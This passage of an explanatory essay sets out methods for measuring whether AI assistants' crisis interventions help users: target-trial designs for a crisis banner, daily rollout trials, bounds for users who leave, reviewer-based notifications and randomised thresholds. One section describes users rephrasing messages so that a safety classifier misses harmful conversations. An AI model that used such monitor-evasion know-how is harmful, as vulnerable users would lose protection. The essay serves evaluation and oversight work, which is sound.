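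This analysis included only flags that were followed by another message and that an AI judge could classify. That left out 28% of the hidden flags and 31% of the visible ones. The analysis would therefore miss a participant who saw a flag and closed the chat to check the claim elsewhere, even though the tool was meant to encourage this.

### The target trial for a crisis banner

Suppose an assistant's classifier gives every user message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the assistant shows a banner with crisis resources when the score reaches 0.80. The company wants to know whether the banner leads more people to seek human help. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, sets out a model protocol as a table, with each part of the trial beside its observational version. For the banner, it could look like this:

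| Part | Target trial | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with a message at 0.80 or above, and no such message or banner in the previous 180 days | Age status, the score of every message, earlier banners |
| Time zero | The moment the message gets its score | Time of scoring |
| Strategies | Show the banner or don't; the assistant replies as usual either way | Whether the banner appeared on the screen |
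| Assignment | At random, once per person | Rollout group and its start date |
| Main outcome | Contact with a helpline, a professional or a trusted person within 7 days | Survey invitations and answers in both groups |
| Second outcome | Another serious crisis conversation within 28 days | Ratings by people who don't know who saw a banner |
| Follow-up | 28 days for everyone, including people who stop using the assistant | Last activity, closed accounts, deleted conversations |
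| Effect sought | The effect of showing the banner at time zero, whatever happens later, among people who would see it | Group at time zero |
| Analysis | Compare outcomes within each day and software version, then average | Versions of the classifier, threshold and assistant |

The eligibility rule excludes people who have recently seen the banner, because those still using the assistant may be the ones who didn't mind it. Hansford and colleagues give a medical example. Women already taking hormone therapy appeared to have less heart disease than non-users, but a later trial found that women given the therapy had more. Other researchers also found an increased risk when they reanalysed the same observational data by comparing women who were just starting therapy with those who weren't.

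Clicks on the banner can't be the main outcome, because the control group has no banner to click. The log doesn't include calls to helplines. Anthropic doesn't send conversations or account details to helplines or to Koko, the nonprofit that provides its safety-planning tool, so neither can match a caller to a Claude account. The most practical substitute is probably a survey sent to both groups the same length of time after the crossing.

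Evaluators can't tell from the log alone why a user stopped typing. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis, and 16% reported going to sleep afterwards. One of them had become frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline, and they never called. In a log, this person would look the same as someone who stopped typing to phone a friend.

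Claude already recommends human support in its replies, so a trial like this would measure only what the banner adds. A trial of ChatGPT's rerouting would measure a broader effect, because a different model writes the reply. In Fu's example, an analyst comparing kidney transplants from living and deceased donors adjusts for differences between the recipients but not between the donors, because the quality of the kidney is part of the treatment. Similarly, the new model's tone and reply length are part of the rerouting, so adjusting for them would remove some of its effect.

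### A small trial every day

Fu recommends a sequential design when one group starts an intervention and the other doesn't. During a staged rollout of the banner, each day's newly eligible users form a small trial. In each trial, the analyst compares users whose accounts already have the banner with not-yet-treated controls, whose accounts the rollout hasn't reached.

Daily trials also protect the comparison from software changes. Suppose the banner has no effect, and between two days the company expands the rollout and installs a classifier that picks up milder messages. The table shows how many users have another serious crisis conversation.

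| | With the banner | Without the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, old classifier | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Day 2, new classifier | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Both days combined | 70 of 600 (11.7%) | 230 of 1,400 (16.4%) |

Within each day, users who saw the banner and users who didn't had the same crisis rate. In the combined figures, the banner appears to prevent almost 5 crises per 100 users only because a larger share of the milder cases saw it. To estimate the effect on the treated, the analyst averages the daily differences, weighting each by the number of people who saw the banner that day. Someone who becomes eligible again after 180 days can enter a second trial.

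### Where doubly robust matching fits

After the rollout, every message that scores 0.80 or higher triggers a banner. Scores therefore don't overlap between messages with and without banners, and doubly robust matching can't estimate the banner's effect. The company would have to use the staged rollout, a comparison of users just above and below the threshold, or virtual alerts from before the launch.

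Virtual alerts are computed from old conversations, some of which users may have deleted. If people are especially likely to delete conversations about suicide, the pre-launch group will be missing some of the most serious cases. Running the classifier silently before launch would avoid this, but the company would be identifying people at risk and not acting on the information. Comparing people just below and just above the threshold is also difficult in a chat, because someone who scores 0.79 may send a message that scores 0.85 a minute later. The two groups would then have nearly the same experience.

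Matching is more promising for ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature, because reviewers decide which flagged cases lead to a notification. Time zero is when the case is flagged, and the controls are users with similar scores that day whose contacts ChatGPT hasn't notified. Everyone in the comparison has already chosen a contact and, according to OpenAI, has been told that ChatGPT may notify that person. The estimate would therefore measure the effect of the notification alone, and only among people who use the feature.

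The review takes time, so the analyst would need a grace period and the copying method described for sepsis alerts. Delays can vary a lot. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, moderators shared crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last assessment question, with a standard deviation of 557 seconds.

Matching on the score alone would not be enough, because reviewers also read the conversation. If they notify contacts only when a user describes a specific plan, notified users will be in more danger than others with the same score, and notifications may appear harmful. The log must therefore keep the text the reviewers saw, their severity ratings and their reasons. An analyst could summarise the text numerically, as Kireyev did with prompts, and then use an outcome model to adjust for remaining differences within matched pairs.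 This still fails if every reviewer would make the same decision about the same text, because there would again be no overlap.

Assigning cases to reviewers at random would provide better evidence. Suppose one reviewer notifies the contact in 60% of cases and another in 40%, and 18% of the first reviewer's users have another crisis, compared with 20% of the second's. Dividing the difference in crises by the difference in notifications gives −2/20, or 10 fewer users with another crisis per 100 notifications. That estimate applies to cases on which the reviewers would disagree. It assumes that the second reviewer never notifies a contact when the first wouldn't, and that the reviewers affect users only through this decision. The second assumption would fail if one reviewer also worked much faster.

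### Users who leave

An intervention can change who remains in the log, as Kireyev's results for refusals suggest. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI companions, found 60 threads about automatic rerouting to safety models, with a strongly negative tone, and 156 about experiences with different models and moving between platforms. It is therefore risky to assume that nobody leaves, although these counts don't measure how many people do.

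Suppose 1,000 people see the banner and 1,000 similar people don't. In the banner group, 150 leave the service, and 85 of the remaining 850 have another crisis conversation. In the control group, 50 leave, and 114 of the remaining 950 have another crisis conversation. Among people who stayed, the rate is 10% with the banner and 12% without it, so the banner seems to help a little.

But nobody knows what happened to the 200 people who left. If everyone who left the banner group had another crisis and nobody who left the control group did, the rates would be 23.5% and 11.4%. If the reverse happened, they would be 8.5% and 16.4%. The banner's effect could therefore be anything from 7.9 fewer crises per 100 people to 12.1 more.

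An analyst can narrow this range by giving extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left, but the log may not record why people leave. It would be better to email a random sample of leavers from both groups, and to report the difference in leaving rates as a separate result. Neither leaving nor staying is a good measure of safety. For example, a company that judged its banner by how many users kept chatting would count a person who stopped to call a helpline as a failure.

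### When the monitor also measures the harm

Counting later flags is the simplest way to count later crises, but it uses the system under evaluation to measure the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations in the month before a launch and 1,000 in the month after. Before the launch, the classifier detects 80% of them. Afterwards, users learn which phrases trigger the intervention and rephrase them, so the classifier detects only 40%. The number of flags drops from 800 to 400, and harm appears to have halved even though the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

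Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal the mistake. Suppose there are 100,000 conversations each month and all the flags are correct. Before the launch, 200 of the 99,200 unflagged conversations are harmful, and after it, 600 of the 99,600 are. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 10 harmful ones in the first month and 30 in the second. Scaling these counts up to all unflagged conversations and adding the 800 and 400 flagged ones gives about 1,000 harmful conversations in each month.

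Real crises are often rarer than this. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 5,000 messages would contain only two or three on average. Auditors can sample messages with middling scores more heavily, then weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. A message with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten. Auditors also read private conversations that nobody had flagged, so access to them needs strict limits.

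The same concern applies to before-and-after figures such as the 65% fall in substandard replies from ChatGPT. OpenAI used its own definitions to find the conversations and grade the replies, and it warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because the tools change.

Outcome raters shouldn't know which users saw the banner, though they may find out from a transcript if a user complains about it. Kireyev points out that labelling errors unrelated to the outcome shrink an estimated effect towards zero, while errors related to it can change the sign. Even a blind rater may be unreliable. Elangovan and colleagues' AI judge wasn't told which week a message came from, and on 45 cases where two researchers agreed, it matched them 86.7% of the time on whether the user had scrutinised the reply. But most messages showed no scrutiny, which made chance agreement likely, and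 after correction for chance the agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect).

### Several accounts and changing models

A person with two accounts may see the banner on one and continue the conversation on the other. If 20% of the people in the control group had seen the banner on another account, and it had its full effect on them, a true effect of 5 percentage points would be measured as 4. Assigning people rather than accounts to groups would prevent this, where the company can legitimately link the accounts.

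Heavy users also make estimates look more precise than they are. For one group of GPT-3.5 users, Kireyev found that refusals appeared to increase the probability of another message by 8.2 percentage points. The result would have been statistically significant if every conversation had been independent, but grouping conversations by user made the standard error more than six times as large, and the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2 points. Much of the apparent increase came from users who retried the refused request. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. Kireyev identified users by internet address, which people can share or change. A company could use its own account records instead.

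An estimate can also go out of date quickly. The negative effect of a refusal shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points across three GPT-4 versions released within a year, though the users may have changed as well. Anthropic regularly updates its detection system, and OpenAI has described tuning its blocking thresholds because its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. With safety notes, a flagged conversation may now also affect how ChatGPT replies in a later one. If a company can't keep its software unchanged for the 28 days of follow-up, it should at least make each change for both groups at the same time.

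### Varying the threshold at random

A company can create overlap by varying the threshold slightly. Suppose the assistant keeps showing the banner to everyone who reaches 0.80, but also gives each person a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0.70 and 0.80. A person enters the study with their first message that scores in this range. At a score of 0.73 the probability of seeing the banner is 30%, and at 0.78 it is 80%.

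The company knows these propensity scores because it set them, so a doubly robust estimator doesn't need a good outcome model, as long as no outcomes are missing. The analyst might drop cases with risk scores very close to 0.70 or 0.80, where one of the groups would be tiny.

The draw has to happen once per person. If the assistant drew again for every message, someone who sent ten messages, each with a 50% chance of triggering the banner, would have a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once, and almost no one would be left in the control group.

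Koko has already run a trial with a similar structure. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a short automated intervention to increase the use of crisis services. According to the trial's record, *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, the app randomised users when they opened it, and the study included those whose posts the app's classifiers later flagged as signalling a crisis. The outcome was whether users reported using crisis resources.

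Suppose such a trial measures whether people seek help, and 10% of those without a banner contact someone within a week. The trial would then need only about 3,800 survey answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 12%. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 people a week. Detecting a change in suicides would still require a far larger study, as it did at VHA.

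Random variation is easier to defend when it only adds banners. Everyone at or above 0.80 still sees one, and the assistant still recommends human support in its replies. The company should also show the banner to anyone who states a plan or an intention to die, whatever their score, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial. Anthropic says it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. Nobody has measured whether extra banners help people or drive them away, so it is unclear whether a company with this view should simply lower its threshold for everyone.

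Randomising refusals is harder to justify because, as Kireyev notes, the model would have to comply with risky requests it would otherwise refuse.

As with a threshold comparison, the results may not hold for users with a risk score of 0.98. Withholding the banner from such users would be wrong, but a trial could randomly assign each of them one form of support, such as a helpline number or a link to a safety plan.

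Besides the records that Kaiser's virtual alerts required, the company has to log each person's threshold and the probability of the action at that moment. If a two-hour pause holds back some banners, the company has to apply the same pause to virtual alerts. It also has to record the time of each reviewer's decision and the probability of selecting each audited conversation. Scores, thresholds and probabilities contain no conversation text, so the company can keep them after deleting the messages, but it has to finish any rescoring with a new classifier before the deletion date.
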